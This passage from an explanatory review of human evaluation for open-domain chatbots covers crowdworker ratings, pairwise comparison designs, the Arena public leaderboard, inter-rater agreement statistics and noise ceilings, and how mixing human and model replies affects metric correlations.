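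2. After each conversation, the worker marks from 0 to 100 how far they agree with seven statements, for example that the conversation was interesting or that the chatbot was repetitive.
3. One of the six chatbots is a decoy. It answers with random lines from other conversations, in which a program has replaced some of the words. The researchers drop any worker whose marks for the decoy are not significantly lower than for the others.
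4. They standardise the remaining marks by subtracting each worker's own average and dividing by that worker's standard deviation. An 80 from someone who averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes +1, and so does a 60 from a harsher worker who averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20.
5. They average the standardised marks for each chatbot.

They tested five models, each with and without a persona (a few sentences describing an invented character), which made ten systems. Then they repeated the whole experiment. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed the decoy check, and in the second, 139 of 248 did. The ten systems' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969.

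This is strong evidence that live ratings can be reliable, but the ten systems differed greatly in quality. The same six systems ranked highest in both runs, and the other four, all based on older kinds of neural network, ranked lowest. Among the top six alone, the published averages from the two runs correlate at about 0.82, and the system that came sixth in the first run came fourth in the second. Significance tests on pairs of systems agreed across the two runs 84% of the time, at a lenient threshold of 10%. Ratings of the statement about sounding robotic were the least repeatable, with a correlation of 0.646.

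Ji and colleagues also used their human scores to check automatic metrics. Across the ten systems, BLEU-4 had a correlation of −0.88 with these scores, so it ranked the systems nearly in reverse order. USR had a correlation of −0.23, although it had ranked systems perfectly in its own validation study.

Each run cost no more than $250, but only because the pay was low. Workers got $0.99 for six conversations of about 6.7 minutes each, which works out to roughly $1.50 an hour. At $20 an hour, the rate Finch and colleagues aimed to pay their annotators, the first run would have cost about $3,400.

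### Choosing between two conversations

ACUTE-Eval separates the chatting from the judging. Researchers first collect conversations between people and each of two chatbots. An annotator then sees one conversation from each chatbot side by side, with the chatbots' lines in colour and the humans' in grey, and picks the better chatbot. The researchers repeat this with many pairs and use a binomial test to check whether one chatbot wins significantly more than half the time.

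Li and colleagues tested how the wording of the question affected agreement between annotators. They showed about 20 annotators the same pair of conversations, one with a human and one with a weak chatbot. When asked which speaker was interesting if one had to be interesting and the other boring, 86.7% agreed. When asked which was more boring to talk to, 69.6% agreed. That gap amounts to three or four people, and the test used a single hand-picked pair.

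They also present ACUTE-Eval as more sensitive than ratings, meaning that it more often finds a significant difference between two systems. Their results only partly support this. On conversations about Wikipedia topics, ACUTE-Eval separated eight pairs of systems and ratings separated six. For nine pairs on PersonaChat, earlier papers had published ratings of how engaging the systems were. Those ratings separated five of the pairs, and ACUTE-Eval separated three.

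It separated all nine with self-chat, in which a chatbot plays both sides of the conversation. Self-chat is also much cheaper, since nobody has to talk to the chatbot. But one model, from the company Hugging Face, quickly broke down when talking to itself and lost to all six other models, though it ranked fourth of the seven in conversations with people. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot, used self-chat for some choices of model and settings during development, and conversations with people only at the final stage.

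### Choosing a reply at every turn

A person can also compare chatbots while talking to them. In one design that Smith and colleagues tested, the person sends a message, sees a reply from each of two models in random order, and picks the better one. The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation, which continues until each side has spoken six times.

In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) extended this to four models at once, all based on GPT-2. They also tried letting people select every acceptable reply instead of only the best. Unusually for this field, they calculated in advance how many turns they would need. When people must choose between two models, 196 turns are enough to detect a 60–40 split in four out of five experiments, while a 55–45 split would need almost 800.

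The calculation treats each turn as an independent observation, although the turns come in conversations of about ten. One result, a 62–38 win, is based on 199 turns in just 20 conversations. A person's preference for long replies can affect all ten of their choices. Liu, Lange and colleagues checked whether winning one turn gave a model an advantage in the next and found no consistent sign of it, but this doesn't rule out lasting differences in taste between people.

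The study gives a good reason to compare systems directly. When people saw replies from only one model and judged whether each was appropriate, the smallest model scored highest, with 94% approval. In direct comparisons, it lost to a larger model trained on the same conversations. The researchers suspect that some workers in the single-model test approved everything. Careless workers may also skew comparisons by favouring whichever reply they see first. People selected the first of two replies 55% of the time and the second 49% (they could sometimes select both).

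Choosing the better reply at every turn also doesn't quite test a whole conversation. The context contains winning replies from both models, so neither would have had that conversation alone. If one model tends to repeat itself, the other's replies will keep breaking the pattern. Liu, Lange and colleagues themselves say that judging turns is not enough to evaluate a conversation.

### Labelling faults turn by turn

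Developers can't tell what to fix from a low rating or a lost comparison. Finch and colleagues therefore designed ABC-Eval, which replaces broad questions about quality with 16 yes-or-no labels. Annotators read a finished conversation and mark each chatbot reply for problems such as contradicting something the chatbot said earlier, ignoring the user, repeating information or violating common sense. A few labels describe neutral or good behaviour, such as showing empathy. The labels are divided among eight tasks. Before starting a task, annotators practise on three conversations and have their mistakes explained. Those who make too many mistakes on the third can't do the task.

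The main study had 400 conversations, 100 with each of four chatbots. Students held the conversations, which averaged about 30 messages, and professional annotators then judged them with ABC-Eval and three older methods. For each method, the researchers counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots it could separate at the 5% level, using 32 conversations per chatbot. These are the averages over all the labels or questions in each method:

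| Method | Pairs separated, out of 6 | Minutes per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| ABC-Eval | 3.3 | 15.2 |
| Rating every reply from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 19.9 |
| Rating the conversation from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Choosing between two conversations | 0.8 | 4.4 |

The time for ABC-Eval covers only the labels the researchers kept. On average, the labels were no more sensitive than rating every reply, but some were much more sensitive than the rating they would replace. The label for self-contradiction separated five pairs, while the rating for consistency separated two. Finch and colleagues also report that annotators agreed more on most of the labels, and that the labels together explained more of the variation in how the students had rated their own conversations. This comparison slightly favours ABC-Eval, because the researchers used the same 400 conversations to decide which labels to keep.

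Choosing between conversations did worst, contrary to Li and colleagues' claims. Unlike a rating, a choice doesn't record how much better one conversation is than the other. Losing that information may outweigh the benefit of not having to use a scale, at least with only 32 pairs of conversations.

The labels also show developers which problems to work on. Fewer than 1% of the replies were hard to interpret, but 15% to 20% violated common sense and about 10% ignored what the user had just said. Finch and colleagues still consider a simple rating of the conversation perhaps the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and recommend adding their labels to find specific weaknesses.

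### Five designs on the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues compared five evaluation designs on three pairs of models. Each pair included the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. Its opponents were the same model without a minimum reply length, a 90-million-parameter version, and a version trained only on Reddit, with no further training on dialogue. The table shows how often the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot won on the question of which model people would prefer for a long conversation.

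| Design | Against shorter replies | Against smaller model | Against Reddit-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choice between conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choice between self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Judging each reply of one model | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rating one model at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No design was best for all three pairs. Choosing at every turn showed the Reddit-only model's weakness most clearly, probably because its replies often made little sense and the person in the conversation noticed immediately. It showed no difference between the large and small models, for which a rating at the end worked slightly better. Side-by-side comparisons were much better at detecting the difference in length.

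The researchers expected BlenderBot to be the better model in every pair, so they counted a higher win rate for it as greater sensitivity. They also chose which turns to include, and how to combine them, to maximise BlenderBot's lead. This is a reasonable way to see the best each design can do, but a developer who doesn't know which model is better can't tune the analysis this way. A high win rate also doesn't show that a design measures quality. Putting two conversations side by side makes it obvious which chatbot writes more, and if people favour longer text, the 82% partly reflects that preference.

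### Public voting

The largest comparison of chatbots is Arena, a public website that began as a research project called Chatbot Arena and was known as LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, gets replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Its operators argue that keeping the models anonymous and having constantly changing prompts and voters reduces bias and reflects real use. The site had over 240,000 votes when its founders described it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard listed 427 models, based on 9.2 million votes. Arena has other leaderboards for uses such as agents and images.

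Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. The points work like chess ratings, so a 7-point lead means voters would prefer the leader about 51% of the time. Even against the model in 15th place, with 1,493 points, it would win only about 55% of the time. Millions of votes are enough to detect such small differences, but a user would hardly notice them.

Most of the votes are about short conversations. On the original site, voting revealed the models' names and ended the conversation, and Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, suggested changing the interface to encourage longer ones. Since May 2025, users have been able to continue after a vote. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) covers the first two months of the new version. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, and only 18% of those came after more than one turn. Together,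 these figures mean that roughly 58% of all votes compared two replies to an opening prompt, and about 12% compared longer conversations held with the same two models from the start.

The other 30% came later in a session. After each vote, the site draws two new models and gives them the conversation so far, including the winning reply, so they continue a conversation that other models began, much as in single-turn reply scoring. This seems to affect the results. Google's Gemini models did worse in later votes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline was much smaller when the previous winning reply had also come from a Gemini model. LMArena takes this as a sign that these models do better with context from their own family, but people who have just voted for a Gemini reply may simply like its style.

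The best-known criticism of the site is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). It found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. It counted 27 such versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Picking the best score inflates it even if nobody cheats. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average, which is twice the current gap between first and second place.

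Private testing was common. LMArena itself counted more than 300 pre-release tests by May 2025, and it defends them as a way for developers to learn from users' feedback. It says that it treats all models the same and ranks only publicly released ones with longer-term support, so that anyone can try them and check the results. This policy prevents a company from getting a ranking for a model that nobody else can use, but the company can still test more versions than its competitors can and release the one with the luckiest score. New votes after the release would correct a score that was high by chance if the ranking excluded the earlier votes.

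### The cost of real conversations

Live conversations lose the fairness of testing every system on the same contexts, because each human partner takes the conversation in a different direction. In the study by Ji and colleagues, two workers with the same assignment chose the same topic in only 5% of conversations. These differences largely averaged out because each system had around 100 usable conversations. When the researchers gave workers a topic in a third run, the systems' scores had a correlation of 0.984 with those from the first. A developer with only ten conversations per system can't count on the differences averaging out.

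Each system needs so many conversations that researchers can test only a few systems. Finch and colleagues needed 46 students to talk to four chatbots, and labelling all 400 conversations once would take about 100 hours at 15.2 minutes each. With direct comparisons, the number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of systems. Li and colleagues had 28 pairs with seven models and a human, and twenty systems would make 190. Judging several models at every turn reduces the work, and so does a ranking like Arena's, which doesn't need votes on every pair.

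Results are also hard to repeat. Smith and colleagues found that ratings of single models depended strongly on the day of collection, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available. They therefore had to test all four models at the same time instead of using earlier scores as a baseline. Public voting can't be rerun on the same questions either, because voters write their own prompts and, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, almost none recur with another pair of models.

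ACUTE-Eval partly avoids this, because annotators can compare a new chatbot's conversations with stored ones from an older system. But the people who talked to the older system may have had different instructions or been less talkative, and greying out their lines doesn't remove their influence on what the chatbot said.

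## Whether raters agree, and what agreement shows

Ratings of single replies or whole conversations are of little use if other people would have given quite different ones. Researchers usually check this with a single agreement figure, which depends heavily on what they asked, which raters they kept and which statistic they chose.

### Different questions, different agreement

Before collecting the data for their metric ADEM, Lowe and colleagues tried out several questions on crowdworkers. These were the median kappas between raters:

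| Question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| How good is the reply overall? | 0.63 |
| How on-topic is it? | 0.57 |
| How informative is it? | 0.31 |
| How much background does the context require? | 0.05 |

People agreed fairly well on whether a reply was good but hardly at all on how much background knowledge a reader needed. Agreement also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked how specific a reply was, kappa was 0.12. They suspected that the term was hard to understand, so they instead asked how common the reply was, with clearer examples, and kappa rose to 0.31.

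They also replaced the question about background with a yes-or-no question about whether the context made sense. Raters now seemed to agree either almost perfectly or not at all, with kappas above 0.9 or below 0.1. This may be due more to how kappa is calculated than to the raters, who saw only ten contexts. Suppose one rater says yes to all ten and another says yes to nine and no to one. They agree 90% of the time, but chance alone would also produce 90% agreement, so kappa is 0. If the first rater had also said no to that one context, kappa would be 1.

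In the end, Lowe and colleagues asked raters only about overall quality. Raters had agreed well on topicality, but those scores added little because they had a correlation of 0.72 with the overall scores.

Newer studies show the same pattern. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers answer 18 questions on 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. A single rating had a reliability of 0.30 for satisfaction and for the accuracy of the recommendations, but only 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for humanness. Many of the more reliable scores also rose and fell together. The researchers call this a halo effect, meaning that raters form one general impression and base most of their answers on it.

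In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, three people answered several questions about the same conversations. On one binary question, the kappas between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. When the raters chose the better of two replies, the kappas ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. Agreement on one question is therefore poor evidence of agreement on another, even when the conversations are the same.

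### What happens when researchers drop raters

The 0.63 for overall quality isn't quite comparable with the other figures in ADEM's table. It comes from the main survey, where Lowe and colleagues removed everyone who failed an attention check or had a kappa below 0.2 and took the median of the rest. The other figures come from early trials, where they didn't filter raters by agreement.

Removing raters who disagree with the others is bound to raise the median kappa. If ten raters have kappas of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, the median is 0.475. Removing the three lowest raises it to 0.55, although no ratings have changed. If each rater's kappa is an average over comparisons with all the others, the remaining seven kappas will also rise, because they no longer include comparisons with the three removed raters.

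Luck raises the figure further, because some raters will have passed the filter by happening to agree with others on the replies they shared, and they would agree less on new ones. ADEM's raters had only five contexts in common, or about 20 replies. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) estimated that kappa has a margin of error of about 0.1 with 50 items. With 20, it would be about 0.16.

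Something similar seems to have happened to Lee and colleagues themselves. For each of two sets of guidelines, they gave ten crowdworkers a screening task and kept those whose average kappa with the researchers was above 0.7. Three workers qualified for one set and four for the other. On the main task, the kappas among the qualified workers averaged only 0.22 and 0.36. This is a large drop, although the screening kappas measured agreement with researchers rather than with other workers.

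Filtering raters is still sensible, since some crowdworkers click at random. But a filter based on agreement can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with unusual taste. Researchers should measure how well the remaining raters agree on replies that weren't used for filtering.

### One set of ratings, two very different statistics

In *Predictive Engagement*, Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2020) asked 49 crowdworkers how engaging they found 297 chat replies, with five workers rating each reply. They report a mean kappa of 0.52 between raters, which indicates moderate agreement, and a mean Pearson correlation of 0.93, which indicates almost perfect agreement.

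The two statistics treat disagreement differently, which may explain part of the gap. Suppose one rater gives four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter rater gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their Pearson correlation is 1, because the marks rise in step. Ordinary kappa is −0.23, because they never give the same mark. Kappa with weights proportional to the distance between marks is 0.33. If different raters mark different replies, strictness matters, because a reply can score badly just because its rater was strict. Strictness matters much less if every rater marks every reply, or if researchers first standardise each person's marks, as Ji and colleagues did.

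Even so, 0.93 would be remarkably high for agreement between two individuals, given that the volunteers who rated replies for RUBER averaged below 0.5. Ghazarian and colleagues don't explain why their two figures differ, but the higher one may involve averages.

Müller and colleagues calculated reliability with a second statistical model, which gave exactly 0 for 17 of their 18 questions. They attribute the zeros to differences in how strict the raters were, but a problem with fitting the model looks more likely. The formula behind their higher figures also treats differences in strictness as error, and they assigned conversations to raters at random, so the two models should have given similar results.

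### Why averages agree better, and how noise limits a metric

Averages agree better than individual marks because random errors partly cancel out, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the true scores of the replies in a study have a variance of 0.4, and the random error in one person's marks has a variance of 0.6. A single rating then has a reliability of 0.4. If raters err independently, averaging *n* of them leaves the variance of the true scores unchanged and divides the variance of the error by *n*. The average has a reliability of

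*R* = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/*n*)

For five raters, this is 0.4 / 0.52, or 0.77. For any single-rater reliability ρ, the same reasoning gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

*R* = *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

This explains how Liu and colleagues' raters could have a median kappa of only 0.55 while the average ratings from two groups of about a dozen raters each correlated at about 0.95. If we treat the kappa as the reliability of one rater, the formula gives a correlation of 0.94.

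The limit on metrics follows from the same model. Imagine a perfect metric that returns the true score *T* of every reply, and let *X* be the average human rating. Because *X* is *T* plus errors that have nothing to do with *T*, the covariance of *T* and *X* is simply the variance of *T*. The correlation is therefore

Var(*T*) / √[Var(*T*) · Var(*X*)] = √[Var(*T*) / Var(*X*)] = √*R*

No metric can be expected to do better than this, which is why researchers call it the noise ceiling. These are the values when one rating has a reliability of 0.4:

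| Raters per reply | Reliability of the average | Ceiling for a metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Going from one rater to five raises the ceiling by 0.25, but going from 10 to 25 raises it by only 0.04. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares language models with human judgements of meaning, uses this square root as its ceiling. A second estimate, made by splitting the raters into halves, was within 0.005 of the first.

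Dividing a metric's correlation with human ratings by the ceiling estimates how well it would correlate with noise-free ratings. Lowe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 for ADEM, and the earlier ceiling of 0.79 gives a corrected correlation of 0.55. But that ceiling assumes a reliability of 0.63, which the filter probably made too high. If the real reliability were 0.4, the ceiling would be 0.63 and the corrected correlation 0.69, so overestimating agreement between raters makes a metric look worse than it is.

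Real studies rarely have the same number of ratings for every item, and raters disagree more about some items than others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) gives a version of the ceiling that allows for both. It takes the variance of the average ratings, subtracts the part that rater disagreement alone would produce, and calculates the ceiling from the rest. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three or more ratings each.

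One of Cumlin's examples is a program that predicts how good a speech recording sounds. Its correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.87 over a whole dataset but only 0.62 on clean recordings. The ceiling also fell, from 0.95 to 0.82, probably because clean recordings sound much alike, so there are fewer clear differences for listeners to agree on. The program performed worse on clean recordings even relative to the ceiling, but by less than the raw correlations suggest.

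The ceiling accounts only for random error, so a preference that all raters share, such as one for long replies, counts as part of the true score. Cumlin also assumes that a repeat study would use a similar group of raters with similar biases.

With a fixed budget, every extra rating of one reply means one fewer for another, which is why ADEM's replies got only one rating each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined this trade-off by repeatedly sampling raters and items from existing safety and toxicity ratings. Accounting for differences between raters made results less statistically significant, and collecting more ratings per item was an efficient way to offset this.

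### Rating scales

A different kind of scale might also make raters more consistent. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, compared four designs, with 40 crowdworkers for each. The workers read 50 Reddit conversations, each with replies from three chatbots and a human, and judged the chatbots' replies for readability and coherence in one of these ways:

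- On a Likert scale, they gave each reply a mark from 1 to 6.
- With a fixed standard, the human reply counted as 100, and they gave the other replies any number from 0 to 999 in proportion.
- With a calculated standard, an automatic formula set the value of the human reply.
- With ranking, they put the replies in order from best to worst.

The table shows the intraclass correlation, a common estimate of reliability, and the rank correlation between the two qualities.

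| Design | Readability | Coherence | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Fixed standard | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Calculated standard | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales are more reliable than the Likert scale or ranking. The fixed standard did best, although they mark its 0.95 as not statistically significant. The evidence against the Likert scale is weaker, because it came last mainly on another version of the statistic, which counts differences in strictness between raters as error. That version lowers the Likert figures to 0.59 and 0.77 but hardly changes those for the other designs. Raters who rank replies can't differ in strictness, because they all assign the same ranks, and the researchers had normalised the numbers from the two continuous designs, which may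 have removed most differences in strictness there too.

These figures also look higher than most studies could achieve, because they seem to describe averages over all 40 workers. When the researchers split the Likert group in two, reliability for readability fell from 0.75 to 0.58 among 15 slower workers and 0.61 among 25 faster ones, close to the 0.53 and 0.65 that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for groups of those sizes. By the same formula, the reliability of one worker's ratings was about 0.07, and a study with five workers per reply would reach only 0.27.

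This affects two other findings in the paper, that faster workers agreed more than slower ones and that workers without experience of such studies agreed more than those with it. In every design, the faster and inexperienced groups were larger than the groups they were compared with, which gave their averages an advantage. When we convert the Likert figures to single-worker reliability, the slower workers agree slightly more. The finding about experience holds after the same conversion in every design except ranking.

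The last column of the table is a reason not to choose a scale by reliability alone. On the Likert scale, ratings of readability and coherence were almost unrelated, as one might expect, since a chatbot can write a readable sentence about the wrong subject. With the fixed standard, the two were very closely correlated. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, meaning that the number 100 influenced both ratings too much. If so, some of the extra consistency came from raters no longer distinguishing the two qualities.

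### Groups that agree internally but not with each other

Researchers often improve agreement by discussing difficult cases and writing rules for them. Lee and colleagues tested whether separate research groups would end up with the same rules. They gave six pairs of researchers the same one-sentence definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Each pair rated chatbot replies from 1 to 5, compared results in recorded meetings and then wrote guidelines for crowdworkers.

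Two pairs of raters rated the same 50 replies repeatedly, with a discussion between rounds, until their average kappa reached 0.7, and then moved on to new replies. Both pairs reached 0.7, although their agreement dropped at first when the replies changed. The other four pairs rated new replies every time, and none reached 0.7. Some of the first two pairs' agreement may therefore have come from remembering particular replies.

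The crowdworkers then followed the guidelines. For the four pairs that had new replies every time, the average kappas were:

| | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with the same guidelines | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Workers with different guidelines | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The choice of guidelines made little difference for appropriateness, because all six pairs had asked whether the reply made sense in the conversation. The pairs disagreed widely about how to judge information content and humanlikeness. One pair judged information content by how specific the reply was, while another required at least four sentences of valid information for full marks. Two pairs judged humanlikeness without considering the context, so a reply that merely repeated the user's words could score well, while two others marked such replies down.

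The average scores in the paper's appendix, which cover ten sources of replies including humans, show how much this could matter to a developer. On information content, GPT-3 tied for last under Group 3's guidelines, with 2.77, and came first under Group 4's, with 4.31. On appropriateness, it came first under five of the six sets of guidelines and second under the other.

Group 4's workers had the highest agreement on information content and humanlikeness, with kappas of 0.54 and 0.56. Its guidelines tied both scores to whether the reply made sense and related to the conversation, which is roughly what appropriateness means. Each chatbot's averages for the three qualities are therefore almost the same (4.54, 4.31 and 4.53 for GPT-3). The workers followed clear rules fairly consistently, so their ratings were reliable, but the ratings were probably not valid because all three scores measured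 the same quality.

Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole process, including how they settled difficult cases. Readers could then see what a score for humanlikeness meant, although publishing the process wouldn't make a definition correct.

### Judging form over content

Raters may also look at the wrong things when nobody has told them what to look for. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, showed 780 crowdworkers five texts each and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes of at least 100 words. The crowdworkers were right 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 50% of the time when it was the newer GPT-3, which is no better than guessing. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was close to 0.

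The researchers then analysed 150 of the explanations that people had given in the GPT-3 experiments. About 47% of the points concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25% concerned content. GPT-3 already wrote fluently, so form did little to distinguish its text from human writing. People also drew opposite conclusions from the same features. For example, some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine.

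Practising on three examples with explanations raised accuracy to 55%. This was a significant improvement overall, but not for stories, news or recipes separately.

Chat replies are much shorter than these texts, and rating quality isn't the same as guessing the author. But crowdworkers who rate replies have the same reason to read quickly, since they usually earn a fixed amount per task. They can spot a grammatical mistake at a glance, but they have to read the whole context to notice that a reply contradicts something from six messages earlier. If most raters skim, they may agree well about fluency, and validating a metric against their ratings will mainly show that it measures fluency.

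### When disagreement is a matter of taste

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *GrowLoop* that disagreement about conversation often reflects legitimate differences in judgment rather than defects in the ratings. They had a fixed panel of experts rate how humanlike chatbot replies seemed, and the panel was unanimous on only about half of them. The experts differed over tone and length, what the user was feeling, and whether the chatbot should offer advice. One rater might find a brief reply to an upset user cold, while another finds it tactful. More training wouldn't settle this, because neither is mistaken.

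Averaging hides such differences. A reply marked 5, 5, 1 and 1 has the same average as one marked 3 by all four raters, although half the raters loved the first and nobody felt strongly about the second. Adding raters doesn't solve this, because with a hundred of them both averages would be very reliable and still the same. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should publish each person's ratings, not just the combined score.

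Differences in taste can't explain all disagreement between raters, because people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. When they had first called one reply much better, they preferred it again in 74% of cases. When they had called it only slightly better, they preferred it again in 59% of cases, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

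*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports more extreme cases in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, in which the user said "Hello" and the chatbot replied with a standard friendly greeting. Among 683 pairs of very similar exchanges, each pair rated by a single person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs.

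Some researchers argue that some ratings don't express any opinion, because people asked for a number will give one even if they don't care. Other ratings express opinions formed on the spot, which depend on what comes to mind. One person rated the same chatbot reply, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

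Repeating questions reveals this kind of instability, but not whether people understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Each could give the same marks every time and still disagree with the other. The remedy in that case is a clearer question. Lee and colleagues' pairs had this problem with information content, which their guidelines defined in different ways.

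Disagreement is likely to become a bigger problem as models improve. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared texts by leading models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The average of five readers had a reliability of about 0.27, compared with 0.60 in an earlier study where the texts differed more in quality. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.60 would take about 20 readers.

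All seven readers agreed on a few pairs with a clear difference in quality, and some had steady leanings on the rest, so they weren't simply guessing. One reader preferred the reasoning models 70% to 80% of the time on most qualities, while another preferred them only 37% of the time overall. The study suggests that readers gave different weight to the same strengths and weaknesses. Adding readers would make the average more stable, but the average would then depend on how many people of each kind the researchers had recruited.

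Lin and colleagues propose that an automatic judge should have to match the experts' verdict where they agree, but only give a verdict that a reasonable person might reach where they differ. This avoids penalising a judge for siding with one half of a divided panel. But someone still has to decide what is reasonable, and the replies on which everyone agrees are often the easy ones. A developer choosing between two good chatbots mostly has to compare replies on which people are divided, and for these the proposal offers no right answer to test a metric against.

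## How the mix of human and model replies changes the result

A metric's correlation with human judgment depends on which replies are scored, even when the ratings are perfectly reliable. It can change a lot when researchers mix human replies with those of a weak model.

### Differences within and between sources

Suppose half the replies in a pool come from people and half from a model, and both the raters and the metric score the human replies higher on average. The metric's scores will then correlate with the raters' scores across the whole pool, even if the metric can't distinguish good replies from bad ones within either half.

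This follows from how covariance works. Covariance is the average product of two distances, here the distance of a reply's mark *x* from the average mark and the distance of its metric score *y* from the average score. Each distance is the sum of the reply's distance from its source's average and that source's distance from the overall average. Multiplying out the sums gives

Cov(*x*, *y*) = Σ *p*ₖ Covₖ(*x*, *y*) + Σ *p*ₖ (x̄ₖ − x̄)(ȳₖ − ȳ)

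where *p*ₖ is the share of the pool that comes from source *k*, Covₖ is the covariance among that source's replies, and x̄ₖ and ȳₖ are the source's averages. The cross terms vanish because distances from a source's own average add up to zero. The first sum is the covariance within sources, and the second depends only on the source averages. Variances split in the same way.

Suppose two sources contribute equal numbers of replies. Within each source, human marks and metric scores both have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated. One source averages 2 points higher on both, so each source's averages lie 1 point above or below the overall averages. The covariance is 0 within sources and 1 × 1 = 1 between them, and both pooled variances are 1 + 1 = 2. The pooled correlation is therefore 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5, although the metric is useless within either source.

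The result also depends on the proportions. These are the pooled correlations for the same useless metric:

| Gap between the averages | Half the replies are human | One in five | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

A program that only detected human authorship, scoring every human reply 1 and every model reply 0, would do even better. With equal numbers of human and model replies and a gap of 2 between their marks, it would reach 0.71.

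These correlations are real, in that the metric predicts which replies get higher marks. But a developer comparing two versions of a model is scoring only model replies, so it doesn't help that the metric can recognise human ones.

Pooling can also lower a correlation. Suppose a metric correlates at 0.4 with raters' marks within each source and gives both sources the same average score, but the raters' average marks for the two sources differ by 2. The metric doesn't predict the variance this gap adds to the marks, so the pooled correlation falls to 0.28. If the useless metric in the first example had given higher scores to the source that raters liked less, its correlation would have been −0.5.

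### One pool, split in half

Ghazarian and colleagues published correlations for a mixed pool of replies and separately for its human and model halves. They wanted to know whether a metric that predicts how engaging a reply is could improve on metrics that check only relevance. The pool had 600 replies to 300 messages from DailyDialog, a collection of human-written conversations about everyday life. Each message had its original human reply and one from a neural network.

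The researchers tested RUBER's relevance network and a newer version that uses BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn words into vectors that depend on their context. Their own engagement metric also uses BERT and combines the word vectors by averaging them (mean) or taking the largest value in each position (max). The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings, with Spearman correlations in brackets.

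| Metric | 300 model replies | 300 human replies | All 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBER relevance | 0.28 (0.30) | 0.04 (0.02) | 0.24 (0.30) |
| Contextual relevance | 0.55 (0.45) | 0.14 (0.12) | 0.54 (0.55) |
| Engagement, mean | 0.06 (0.16) | 0.46 (0.52) | 0.39 (0.45) |
| Engagement, max | 0.09 (0.03) | 0.53 (0.53) | 0.35 (0.36) |
| Contextual relevance + engagement, mean | 0.48 (0.48) | 0.36 (0.39) | 0.61 (0.64) |
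| Contextual relevance + engagement, max | 0.52 (0.44) | 0.32 (0.39) | 0.60 (0.62) |

The contextual relevance metric worked on model replies but hardly at all on human ones, while the engagement metric did the opposite. Ghazarian and colleagues attribute this to the different flaws in the two sets of replies. Most of the network's replies were off topic, like the remark about the museum in the cooking example, so checking relevance was enough to find the better ones. Raters probably gave an off-topic reply a low mark however lively it was. The human replies were mostly relevant, and the relevance metric gave most of them very high scores. They differed more in whether they were bland, like "That sounds nice", or useful, like "Does she eat meat?"

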